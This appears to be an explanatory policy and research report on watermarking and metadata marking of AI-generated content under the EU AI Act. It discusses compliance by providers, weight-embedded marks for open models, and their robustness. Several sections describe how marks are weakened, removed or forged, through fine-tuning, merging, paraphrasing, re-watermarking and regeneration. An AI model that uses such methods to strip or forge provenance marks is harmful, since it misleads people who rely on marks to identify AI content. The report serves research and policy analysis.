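The code normally requires pictures, sound, video and text in formats such as PDF to carry both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Metadata can carry more information, as OpenAI explains to its users, but watermarks may survive more changes to the file. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that a surviving watermark can also help recover metadata that someone has stripped. Companies may use a single technique if they can show it performs at least as well as the combination.

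Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone. Freshfields, a law firm, interprets the code as exempting texts under 200 tokens in its briefing *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Uuk (2026) puts the threshold at about 150 words in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* and reports that the drafters discussed it with major providers. Many social media posts and product reviews are shorter than that.

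Even 200 tokens may not be enough to detect a watermark if the model had few plausible words to choose from. If only 60 of the 200 tokens in the earlier example were green, z would be about 1.6, too low for a detector set to 1% false positives. The code acknowledges that text watermarks may be unreliable. Until better methods emerge, it lets companies restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers.

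Otherwise, detectors must be available free to anyone who may come across the content. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very large numbers of requests if the detector is expensive to run, but they may not charge regulators, the media or researchers. A company can provide detection by publishing the method, releasing software or offering an online service. An online service is the safest option for watermarks with a secret key because the key never leaves the company.

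Separate detectors for each company are of limited use to someone who doesn't know where a picture came from. IPTC, which maintains a metadata standard for news photographs, notes that fact-checkers have to upload images to each provider's tool by hand. The code therefore requires signatories to make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a common interface for sending queries to the right detector, put a publicly readable signpost in the content, build a shared detector, or use another solution that works comparably well.

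None of this helps with a picture that never had a mark. The code also allows companies to log or fingerprint their outputs and compare a suspicious picture with those records. But this is optional, does not satisfy the code by itself, and cannot cover pictures made on a user's laptop.

The code normally requires signatories to prohibit customers from removing metadata marks. For systems and models under free and open-source licences, signatories only have to say in the documentation that users should leave the marks in place. A stricter rule would interfere with the freedom to modify that these licences grant, and developers would have no practical way to enforce it.

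### How an online service complies

Anthropic signed the code in July 2026, and its marking of Claude's output shows how much a company can do when it runs the model itself. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, every Claude model launched in the EU since 2 August has marked its text from launch, and the company has added marking to earlier models, going back to Claude Opus 3. The watermark is present both in Anthropic's own products and when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic also attaches signed C2PA metadata to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images. It mentions no watermark within the images themselves, although the code normally requires one. This matters less than it would for an image service, because Claude does not generate photorealistic images.

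Old models should not need retraining for their outputs to be marked, because the method changes only how the server samples words. Anthropic can make that change once for every customer.

Customers can still weaken the mark. Text from six of the older Claude models may not carry a reliable watermark if the customer changes certain settings that control how freely the model chooses among words. If a customer makes the model always choose its single most likely word, a watermark based on random draws can't be embedded because there are no random draws.

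Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it does not "yet have a durable way to scope it by region". *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to watermark only text and code generated in the EU. Including code goes beyond what the Commission's guidelines ask for, but the geographical limit is a poor fit for a law whose scope also depends on where outputs are used. If a consultant in Toronto generated a report and sent it to a client in Lyon, it would lack OpenAI's watermark. Anthropic's global watermark would cover such a report without anyone having to predict where it will go.

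Public detection is less advanced than marking. Anthropic's free tool, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, reads signed metadata in the user's browser but does not check text. Anthropic offers text detection in a private preview to regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and other eligible organisations, as the code allows. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, Byrne (2026) reports that Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools.

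### How many services mark their outputs

The most useful survey of marking, by Rijsbosch and colleagues, predates the legal duty. They chose 50 widely used image generators from search results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, and made at least two pictures with each. One prompt was harmless, and the other asked for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read each system's documentation and checked the pictures for metadata, C2PA credentials and the two invisible watermarks they could find public detectors for.

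The study found machine-readable marking in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), including some that marked only part of their output. Twelve used metadata, eight used an invisible watermark, and only Google's Gemini used both.

| Type of system | Systems tested | Systems with some marking |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 10 | 8 |
| Service using another company's model through an interface | 15 | 6 |
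| Open model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App using other developers' models under its own brand | 15 | 3 |

Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems (18%) put one on the picture, and five of those let users remove it, sometimes by paying.

On Hugging Face, five of the ten systems surveyed were popular open models that visitors could try on the model's own page, and none of the five produced a detectable mark. They included models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, though both developers used watermarking elsewhere. The survey also found the open-source watermark in several other companies' apps, but many apps built on the same developers' models had none. A mark that a developer adds in software is often lost when someone else builds the system, even if nobody is trying to hide that the outputs are AI-generated.

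These figures probably miss some marks, since companies may use watermarks that only they can detect. They are also old, because the images date from before the EU duty applied. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026) is the journal version of the same study, not a new survey. Large companies have done more since then. OpenAI, for example, now puts both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark in its images, whereas the survey found only C2PA marking in ChatGPT's.

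The closest successor is an audit of detectors by the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS, published after the rules took effect in August 2026. They looked at 13 large providers and found that seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the others had a detector that recognised all the images from its own AI tool. It is unclear from the public summary whether the marks were missing or the detectors failed to find them. Smaller services may be further behind. Segmind, which offers customers a choice of many models, described its marking work as "in progress, not shipped".

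### Open-weight releases in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of the leading open-weight releases of 2026, so it is unclear which of them come with any marking. The European Commission's list of companies that have signed the code's section on marking is only a rough guide. Black Forest Labs, Mistral, Meta and Cohere are on the list, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent are not. All eight have published open weights. But the code's measures for models are voluntary, so Black Forest Labs could honour every commitment on its own online service and still publish weights that produce unmarked pictures on a laptop.

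## Can a mark be trained into the weights so that every copy carries it?

People who run a model at home can leave out any separate marking program, so the developer's remaining option is to put the mark in the weights. With a weight-embedded watermark, ordinary software loads the file and generates text or pictures as usual, and the output is marked. This works well as long as nobody changes the file. But people often download open models to change them, and much of the recent research is about how much of the mark remains afterward.

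### Teaching a model to imitate a marked copy of itself

The most widely used method for text is watermark distillation, which Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*. It needs two copies of a model. One copy, the teacher, runs with a separate watermarking program, such as the one that favours green words. The other, the student, runs without it. Training adjusts the student's weights, θ, until its probabilities for the next token match the teacher's, by making this quantity as small as possible:

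L(θ) = E[ Σₜ KL( w(p₀(t)) ‖ p_θ(t) ) ]

p₀(t) is the original model's set of probabilities for the token at position t in a training text, w(p₀(t)) is the same set after the watermarking program has altered it, and p_θ(t) is the student's set. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The formula adds this up over all positions in a text and averages over many texts (E). If the result is small, the student produces green words more often even without the watermarking program, and the usual detector can count them.

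The training texts can be ordinary human writing, since the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In another variant, the student trains only on the teacher's marked text, which came to 640,000 samples in the experiment. An outsider who collects enough of a company's marked text can train a different model to produce the same mark. Gu and colleagues therefore warn against using a watermark to blame a particular model for a text.

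They tested both variants on Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. When only the preceding token determined the green list, fewer than one unmarked text in a hundred million would score as high as the student's typical 200-token text. When the two preceding tokens determined it, about one in ten would, which makes the mark useless for detection. Training for five times as long improved this only to about one in eighty. The two-token mark is probably harder to learn because the student has to memorise a list for each pair of tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion pairs.

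A distilled mark doesn't depend on the user's settings, because the preference for green words is already in the model's probabilities. Making the model choose its most likely token every time defeats any watermark that depends on random draws, but in Gu and colleagues' tests this setting made the distilled mark stronger.

### Editing the weights directly

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) marks a model without further training. It adds a small random number to each weight in one layer, and the list of these numbers, ξ, is the secret key. Language models tolerate small changes like these, so the text reads much as before.

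Detection is less obvious, because nobody can see the random numbers in a text. The detector runs the text through the model and calculates, for each weight in the layer, how much a tiny increase would raise the probability of that exact text. Call this list of numbers g. The test then measures how well g lines up with the key:

ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

The numerator multiplies each number in the key by the matching number in g and adds the results. The denominator, where σ is the standard deviation of the key and ‖g‖ is the length of g, puts the score on a standard scale. If the text is unrelated to the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 2.33 in 1% of cases. This holds whether a person or another model wrote the text, which is a stronger guarantee against false accusations than most detectors can offer. Text from the marked model tends to score higher because the key helped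 to produce it.

Block and colleagues found that GaussMark was somewhat less detectable than a red-green watermark but reduced text quality much less. In later measurements on Llama-3.1-8B by Scharff and colleagues, GaussMark raised perplexity, a measure of how surprising another model finds the text, from 3.81 to 4.06, while a distilled red-green mark raised it to 5.39. At 1% false positives, the detector caught 89% of GaussMark texts and 98.7% of those with the distilled mark. *MarkTune* (2025) adds a round of training to GaussMark and reports a balance of quality and detection close to that of separate watermarking programs. Detecting GaussMark still takes more computation, because the detector has to run the model on every text it checks, whereas a red-green detector only has to count words.

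### What ordinary changes do to the mark

Durability means that a weight-embedded watermark survives changes to the model, as opposed to changes to the text or picture the model produces. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) proposed it as a requirement in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, after surveying the literature and the popular models on Hugging Face to see how people change models after release. They settled on four changes. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 binary digits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Merging combines the weights of related models to pool their skills. The fourth is fine-tuning, either of all the weights or through a LoRA.

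For each watermark, they marked Llama 2 7B, changed the model and had it continue 100 news-style passages for 200 tokens each. They then counted how many continuations a detector caught when set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts. The table covers GaussMark and two watermarks that normally run as a separate program but were distilled into the weights. One of these is the red-green scheme, and the other takes its random numbers from a fixed secret list. The last column shows results for a scheme by Miranda Christ and colleagues that has a mathematical proof.

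| Change to the model | Distilled red-green | Distilled secret list | GaussMark | Christ and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 77–78% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | 76–89% | 91–97% | not tested |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 15% | 68% | 93% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 76% | 14% | 86% | 94% |
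| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 9% | 48% | 24% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 10% | 29% | 23% |

With only 100 texts per cell, a figure near 50% could easily be off by ten points. Even so, quantization and pruning clearly hardly affect the mark, because both aim to preserve the model's behaviour, and the mark is part of that behaviour. In the simplest case, where a person downloads a compressed version of a marked model to run on a laptop, the text they generate would still carry the mark.

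Fine-tuning weakens the mark because it teaches the model to write like the new training texts, which contain no mark. Five hundred steps of Gloaguen and colleagues' fine-tuning amount to about 8 million tokens, a small job by the standards of the field. After those steps, the detector flagged the secret-list watermark in 9% of the model's texts, compared with the 5% it would flag in texts with no mark.

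Fine-tuning on mathematics seemed to weaken the marks less in news-style texts. After 2,500 steps, the detector still caught 55% of the red-green texts and 66% of the GaussMark ones. The marks were much weaker when Gloaguen and colleagues had the same models answer maths questions. People who fine-tune a model on mathematics presumably want it for mathematics, so the mark fades most in the text they are most likely to produce.

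A more thorough first training helped the mark survive later fine-tuning in GPT-2, a small older model. Distilling the mark with about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million raised detection from 47% to 63%, at 1% false positives, after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text. But the benefit levelled off as distillation got longer, and using 9 billion tokens would be expensive for a large model.

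### Training against merges

Merging matters because it takes little compute and is popular. Scharff and colleagues count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. A user who isn't thinking about watermarks might fine-tune one copy of a marked model on German and another on mathematics, then merge the two to get a model that is good at both.

Scharff and colleagues' answer is to rehearse the merge during distillation. At every training step they make a temporary model by mixing the student with the original, unmarked model:

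θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

θ is the student's weights, θ₀ is the original's, and α is the student's share, which they draw at random between 10% and 100%. They then require this mixed model to imitate the marked teacher:

L(θ) = E[ Σₜ KL( w(p₀(t)) ‖ p_M(t) ) ]

This is the ordinary distillation formula, except that p_M(t), the probabilities of the mixed model, replaces the student's own. The developer still trains and releases only the student, not the mixture. A student whose mark vanishes on dilution scores poorly at most steps, so training pushes it towards a mark that remains readable when the student makes up only part of the mixture. In a test on a smaller model, fixing the share at 30% instead of choosing it at random gave worse detection at every share tested, including 30%.

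The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 500 English prompts, further prompts in German and mathematics, and a detector set to a 1% false-positive rate. Each cell below gives the detection rate first with ordinary distillation, then with the paper's method, merge-adversarial training.

| Model | English text | German text | Maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked model, unchanged | 98.7% / 98.0% | 98.8% / 99.0% | 95.8% / 96.4% |
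| Fine-tuned on German | 35.4% / 33.8% | 14.0% / 17.1% | 25.0% / 28.5% |
| Fine-tuned on maths | 34.9% / 36.1% | 41.4% / 39.8% | 21.4% / 24.4% |
| Equal merge of the German and maths versions | 34.8% / 47.0% | 21.6% / 70.4% | 8.3% / 53.0% |

The method works as designed. Across the merges tested with SLERP, the technique in the last row, it beat ordinary distillation by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. In German, the mark is even clearer in the merged model than in the German version that went into it, plausibly because averaging undoes part of each fine-tuning and the mark can now survive the dilution.

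The middle rows are less encouraging. Merge-adversarial training hardly helps the mark survive fine-tuning, and a detector would miss five out of six German texts from the German version. Even after a merge, it would miss about half of the English and maths texts. The gain was also smaller on the one other model tested, Qwen-2.5-3B. After an equal merge of that model with its unmarked original, detection was 45%, compared with 27% for ordinary distillation.

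A mark detected in only 17% of single texts can still be detectable across many texts. If scores are normally distributed, a 17% detection rate corresponds to an average score of about 1.4, below the detection threshold of 2.33. Scores grow with the square root of the amount of text, so 25 such texts combined should score around 7, which is very strong evidence of the mark. This is little use to a reader with one suspicious product review, but an authority testing an app could generate as much text as it needed to find out whether the app runs on a marked model.

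### Newer attempts to survive fine-tuning

*OpenMarkX* (2025) describes a method designed to make the mark survive fine-tuning. While training the mark, it shifts the weights in a direction estimated from unmarked text, so that the model learns to keep the mark despite such changes. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught 70% of texts after 300 fine-tuning steps and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best earlier methods.

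*OpenStamp* (2026) edits the model's output layer to add a rule that favours certain words. It too reports better resistance to fine-tuning than earlier schemes. But Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, tested it on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and found that, as with earlier schemes, fine-tuning weakened detection far more than quantization or pruning did. After quantization or pruning, the detector still caught 86% to 95% of texts. After 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning, it caught 29% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. Their texts were only 64 tokens long, which makes detection harder, so these figures don't show that OpenStamp is worse than the schemes Gloaguen and colleagues tested.

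Shekhar and colleagues also work out why some changes to the weights damage the mark more than others. At first, the direction of a change matters more than its size. If fine-tuning happens to lower the probability of the words that carry the mark, the evidence weakens quickly, while an unrelated change initially does little harm. Developers cannot choose the direction because they don't know what strangers will train the model on.

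### A mark that nobody can remove without damage

All these results are about particular changes to particular models. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) wanted a proof that would also cover changes nobody has tried. They define the problem as a game in which a challenger marks a good model and hands it to an attacker, who returns an altered version. The attacker wins if the detector no longer finds the mark and the altered version is still close to the original in quality. They call a watermark unremovable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

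The scheme changes the last layer of the model, where each token can have a bias, a fixed amount added to its score. It adds a random number with standard deviation ε to every bias, and the list of these numbers serves as the key. To check a text, the detector adds up the numbers for all the different tokens in it. These roughly cancel out in unmarked text, but tokens with positive numbers turn up more often in marked text, so the total is high.

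The proof treats the biases as a point in a space of n dimensions, where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Marking moves that point by about ε√n in a random direction. An attacker who knew the original point could move back to it, but one who doesn't has to guess a direction, and in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions almost every guess is nearly perpendicular to the way back. Christ and colleagues prove that to lose the mark, the attacker has to move the point by something on the order of εn/√(log n), which by their measure makes the model a bad one. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is very roughly 60 times as far as the marking moved it, leaving aside constant factors.

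The result depends on strong assumptions. The attacker must know nothing about the original biases beyond what can be learned from the marked model, and quality must fall with distance from the original. For detection from text, the proof covers only attackers who change just the last-layer biases, and the text must contain enough different tokens at points where more than one token was plausible. Christ and colleagues argue that someone who could remove the mark by changing other weights could also learn to remove it by changing the biases, but they leave the proof to future work. They also say that no watermark can stop people who can train a good model of their own.

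Their experiments used OPT, an older family of Meta models, and answers of about 300 tokens. With ε at 0.5 or more, the detector caught at least 80% of the answers. With ε at 0.6 or more, it still caught over 80% after the researchers added random noise as large as the mark. Doubling the noise weakened the mark further, but at the strongest setting the detector still caught at least half of the texts when their quality score had dropped to zero out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text. The proof guarantees little for texts this short. At ε = 0.3, its guarantee becomes useful only at roughly 125 different tokens, and most of the answers had fewer than 100.

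Gloaguen and colleagues report that full fine-tuning on web text cut detection of this "unremovable" mark to 24% within 500 steps, with no loss of text quality by their measure. This doesn't refute the theorem, because fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model and brings in a large supply of good unmarked writing, a kind of outside knowledge that the proof assumes the attacker lacks. Anyone who fine-tunes a model has that knowledge, so the theorem doesn't protect the mark against them. Gloaguen and colleagues also object that no prominent open model has biases in its last layer, so a developer would have to add a conspicuous extra part just to hold the mark.

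### Images

Image models offer a more convenient place for a mark. Many of them work mostly on a compressed version of the picture, which a final component, the decoder, turns into pixels. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) retrains only the decoder. The method first trains a separate network, the extractor, to read a hidden string of 48 binary digits from a picture. It then adjusts the decoder until every picture it produces contains the developer's chosen string, while a second term in the training keeps the picture looking the same. Adjusting the decoder takes about a minute on one graphics processor and fewer than 500 pictures. A survey, *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), calls Stable Signature the most representative method of its kind.

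The test for the mark counts matching digits. An unmarked picture should match about 24 of the 48 by chance, and fewer than one in a million would match 41 or more. Fernandez and colleagues detected 99% of the unedited pictures their model had made, using a threshold that would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in a billion.

A developer can also give each customer a decoder with a different string and so trace a picture to the customer who made it. Fernandez and colleagues estimate that a developer with 100,000 customers could identify the right one for 98% of unedited pictures. This doesn't work for a public release, because everybody downloads the same file.

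Because the mark is in the decoder, it should survive changes to the rest of the model. The stranger in the earlier example, who fine-tuned a Japanese company's image model to draw more convincing faces, may never have touched the decoder, in which case the user in Brazil would still get marked pictures. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *AuthenLoRA* that existing techniques fail to carry marks into pictures made with LoRA add-ons, and they propose training a mark into the LoRA along with its style. That could help makers who want to protect their LoRAs against copying, but it depends on the maker wanting a mark.

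Fernandez and colleagues also found it hard to train the mark out of the decoder without visibly damaging the pictures. This was too hopeful, as *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) later reported removing the watermark from the model.

### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

Most of the figures for text describe accidental damage to the mark. The typical user in these experiments just wants a smaller model or one that is better at German. For the law, accidents may matter more than deliberate removal, because they affect companies that are trying to comply. If the Lisbon start-up with the free desktop app relies on the developer's mark but has fine-tuned the model on its own data, it can't assume that the developer's test results still apply, and it should test the version it ships.

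A company in this position can also mark the model again. Scharff and colleagues needed about four hours on four GPUs for ordinary distillation and about six hours on eight for their own method, and Stable Signature takes a minute. The company would then have its own key and would have to provide its own detector, but the training is no serious obstacle. Durability therefore matters most for people who change a model and do nothing about the mark, because they don't know about it or have no duty to keep it.

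If a mark can be lost by accident, someone who sets out to remove it should be at least as effective. Christ and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a sufficiently capable attacker can remove any watermark from a language model's output, so they had to limit what the attacker in their own work knows. The skill and money needed to remove a mark will vary, and a mark that deters casual users still has some value. But with the methods published so far, it would be unwise to base a legal duty on the expectation that watermarks embedded in weights will withstand people who want to deceive.

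### Models that never had a mark

People who want unmarked output can usually get it without removing a mark. The models in these experiments (Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OPT) were available unmarked before the researchers added marks, and anyone who has the original files can keep using them. In early 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues reported almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads. Better marking of future releases won't affect these copies.

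Over time, people will move from the old models to newer ones for demanding work, but many of the uses that worry legislators are not demanding. A fake product review or a short political post doesn't need the best model of the year, and people have already downloaded image models that can produce a convincing photograph of a politician.

Newer models will carry marks only if their developers choose to add them, since European law encourages but doesn't require marks in weights released on their own. The training is cheap, but marking has drawbacks. In Scharff and colleagues' tests, their marked Llama model scored 81.9% on a set of school maths problems and 67.6% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 85.0% and 68.8% for the unmarked original. Developers compete over differences of this size. A mark can also embarrass the developer. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that users can make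 an open model write harmful text with a genuine watermark, which links the text to the developer.

Some developers have reasons to accept these drawbacks. A mark can help them show that a competitor has built on their model in breach of its licence, and the survey of image watermarks describes protecting ownership as the main purpose of Stable Signature. But a developer who wants to catch licence violations only needs to recognise its own model and doesn't have to give the public a detector. A developer that gives its weights away for any use has even less to protect. By leaving the mark out, it avoids the loss of quality and gives people who would rather not have their output marked a reason to choose its model.

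## What can a mark or a detector prove about an output found online?

Suppose a French authority finds the fake rally picture on a social network. To enforce a duty to mark or label it, the authority has to show that AI made the picture and that a particular person or company was responsible for it. It can look for a mark, or run a detector that searches for traces of AI in unmarked content. Both give statistical evidence, so their value depends on how often they are wrong and whether somebody could have tampered with the result.

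The AI Act doesn't set an acceptable error rate. The European Commission's guidelines define "reliability" as accuracy under normal conditions and "robustness" as accuracy after the content has been changed by everyday handling or a deliberate attack. Neither definition sets a minimum accuracy, so authorities and courts will have to rely on what researchers have measured.

### Compression, cropping and screenshots

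Signed metadata is usually lost first, since a social network's ordinary upload process can strip it. Watermarks survive much better. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested 25 configurations of downloadable image watermarks on 85 pictures. After JPEG compression at a common setting, the detector for PixelSeal, the watermark with the best overall balance, still read 98.8% of the binary digits correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The 18 configurations that met the benchmark's basic standards all survived compression, resizing, blurring and changes in brightness.

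Cropping did more damage. When only the middle quarter of each picture was left, the digits recovered from two well-known watermarks, TrustMark and Video Seal, were no more accurate than guesses. PixelSeal kept 83% of its digits, and WAM kept 96%, probably because WAM looks for the mark pixel by pixel.

A screenshot combines several of these changes. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) simulates a screenshot by shrinking a picture to 75% of its size, compressing it and enlarging it again. A watermark that survives compression and resizing separately will probably survive the combination. But people often capture only part of the screen, and a screenshot of just the politician's face also crops the picture severely.

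Results are worse when the tests include deliberate attacks. Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, tested 32 image watermarks against 34 kinds of alteration and found none that withstood them all. In one part of the study, detectors set to flag one unmarked picture in 10,000 caught an average of 59% of marked pictures in a set of small images and 72.5% in a set of large ones. These averages cover 24 watermarks and nearly all the alterations. Rotating a picture by 30 degrees defeated many watermarks that had withstood compression well.

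The alterations that damaged watermarks most used another generative model to redraw the picture. Two of the watermarks that resisted this best are hidden in the starting noise, so they can't help identify a picture if the person running an open model leaves them out.

### Sound and text

Audio watermarks survive ordinary compression well. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests on 46 clips of speech and music, the leading method, AudioSeal, kept 99.7% of its digits after MP3 compression, and WavMark kept all of them. At telephone quality, one version of AudioSeal was read no more accurately than by guessing, because it puts most of its signal at frequencies that a narrow phone line cuts off. The other version was almost unaffected.

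Newer compression software is a bigger problem. A neural codec uses a trained network to compress and reconstruct sound, and the reconstruction may leave out a signal that nobody can hear. Chernin and Fetaya (2026) say in *CRAW* that existing watermarks added to finished recordings fail under neural codecs and noise-removal software, and offer a more robust method. According to *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026), training a watermark to withstand one neural codec doesn't guarantee that it will withstand another, although training with two particular codecs together gave promising results on others. An audio mark could therefore disappear because a messaging app changed its codec, without anyone meaning to remove it.

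Watermarks are weakest in text. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested a scheme with the same kind of detector as the red-green watermark and found that paraphrasing the text or translating it into Chinese and back weakened the mark. Using longer texts restored some of the signal. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Young, Vaughan and colleagues consider every text watermark vulnerable to paraphrasing, whether by hand or with software.

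Translation can also make a detector's stated error rate unreliable. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) sets its detector's threshold on English text, then tests the detector on paraphrases and on German and French translations. The paper warns that a detector set to 1% false positives in English may have a different rate on the altered texts. An expert witness who quotes the 1% should therefore be able to show that it holds for the kind of text in dispute.

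### False alarms

The rate of false alarms depends heavily on what the detector checks for. TrustMark's detector can check whether a picture contains any valid TrustMark code. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran this check four times on each unmarked picture, once on the original and three times after harmless changes. Depending on the version of TrustMark, at least one check gave a false alarm for 5.9% to 15.3% of the pictures. The software corrects errors in damaged codes, so it sometimes turns a meaningless string of digits into a valid code.

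The same detector did much better when the researchers tested pictures for one particular code. They required at least 74 of 100 digits to match. No unmarked picture passed, and in theory fewer than one in a million would. An authority that already suspects a particular company should ask for this second test.

The one-in-a-million figure is calculated on the assumption that an unmarked picture produces random digits. The 85 pictures were consistent with it, but by themselves they could only show that the true false-alarm rate was probably below about 4%. Showing by observation alone that a detector's rate is below one in a thousand would have required 3,688 unmarked samples without a false alarm. The researchers also found that the same file could give slightly different digits on two types of processor, because the software converted colours differently. A laboratory that expects a challenge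 in court should record which machine it used.

### Why no watermark can stop every attacker

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that a "strong" watermark is impossible under certain assumptions. By strong they mean that nobody with realistic computing power can remove the mark from an output without making the output clearly worse. Let Q(x, y) be the quality of output y as a response to prompt x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem states that an attacker who has the prompt and a marked output y can almost always obtain another output, y′, in which the detector finds no mark and for which

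Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y)

The attacker doesn't need the secret key and doesn't even need to know which watermark the company uses.

The first assumption is that the attacker can judge quality, at least up to the standard of the marked output. The second is that the attacker can make random changes that are reasonably likely to preserve quality and that, taken together, can lead to a wide range of other good outputs.

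The result is less surprising given that y′ only has to be as good as y and can differ from it in meaning. A student hiding their use of AI, for example, needs an essay that would get the same grade, and a great many essays would. A detector that rarely gives false alarms can flag only a small share of all possible good essays, so most of the alternatives are unmarked.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the first assumption will become easier to satisfy as models improve, since a model that can write a good answer can usually recognise one. The second is harder to verify, because nobody can survey all the good answers to a prompt. It fails when a prompt has only one correct answer, but such a prompt leaves no room for a watermark either.

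Their experiments suggest the assumptions are realistic enough. They removed three text watermarks from the output of Llama 2 7B with little loss of quality, as judged by GPT-4. The average detection score for the red-green watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, too low to be flagged by a detector set to a 1% false positive rate. They also removed two image watermarks, including Stable Signature.

The theorem concerns outputs, so it applies to a company's online service as much as to an open model on a laptop. It would apply even if nobody could remove Christ and colleagues' "unremovable" watermark from a model's weights, because people could still remove it from the text.

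A "weak" watermark, which survives a specified set of changes, is still possible. It can identify exact copies, help developers keep AI-generated text out of their training data, and make large-scale deception more expensive. Most people who repost a picture have no interest in removing its mark, so a weak watermark may be enough in those cases.

The theorem doesn't excuse providers from marking either, because Article 50(2) requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible. The European Commission says that providers need not use technology that doesn't exist yet. But somebody else may have removed a mark that met this standard, so an authority cannot treat an unmarked picture as proof that its provider broke the law. Slaughter and May (2026) consider it unclear who would be liable for the removal, and whether the platform that carried the picture might be.

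### Forged marks

A mark is also weaker evidence if someone could have added it to content that AI didn't make. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attack" for making genuine material look synthetic or synthetic material look genuine. A politician filmed taking a bribe could benefit if someone added an AI watermark to a copy of the video, and a company could face a complaint about a picture its system never made.

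Some marks are easy to forge by design. Anyone can use the open-source library behind some of Stability AI's and Black Forest Labs' watermarks to put the same mark on a holiday photograph. Finding the mark shows only that somebody ran that software on the picture. A mark that depends on a secret key is better evidence, unless users can extract the key from an app.

Researchers are working on ways to recognise forged marks. *Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication* (2026) shows examples from two such methods, SemBind and SEAL. Each rejected some forged marks and accepted others. A few examples can't establish an error rate, but they show that a forged mark can pass either test.

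Two marks on the same picture can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* examines AI-generated images that have both a watermark and properly signed metadata describing them as edited by a human. The signature can be valid even if the signer lied. A tool that reads only the metadata would point to a human editor, while one that reads only the watermark would point to AI.

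A later mark can also replace an earlier one. Abud and colleagues found that applying most watermarks a second time effectively erased the first mark. If a designer puts a picture from one company's service through another company's service that uses the same watermark, the surviving mark may identify only the second company. A watermark with a secret key could survive if the second mark used a different key.

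Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results. These come from a valid signed record created in a secure environment, or from a watermark that leads back to such a record. This restriction would prevent many mistakes, but local software rarely offers a secure environment, so most outputs of open models would not qualify.

They also warn that a public detector can help attackers check whether their tampering has worked. The EU's code of practice generally requires public detectors for pictures, sound and video. This is probably the right choice, but it makes marks easier to forge and remove.

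The European Commission's code is more helpful on handling evidence. Anyone who checks a file must be able to download a digitally signed result with a timestamp and a hash of the file. A fact-checker can then prove later which file the detector examined and what the result was. If a company with its own detector closes down, it must give the detector to the authorities so that they can still check old content. These measures prevent avoidable disputes, although they don't make the detector more accurate.

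### Content without a mark

The lack of a mark does not show that a picture is genuine. It would make that likely if nearly every AI system added a mark that was hard to remove, but many do not. The picture may come from an open model that never had a mark, from software that left out the marking step, or from a service whose mark was destroyed when the picture was cropped. Looking for a mark provides no information about pictures made with unmarked open models, because the result is the same as for a genuine photograph.

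The opposite mistake is to distrust anything that lacks a signed record of its origin. Young and colleagues worry that legitimate photographs could lose credibility this way. Most existing photographs have no such record, and Young and colleagues don't think an ordinary offline camera can provide a highly reliable one without secure hardware.

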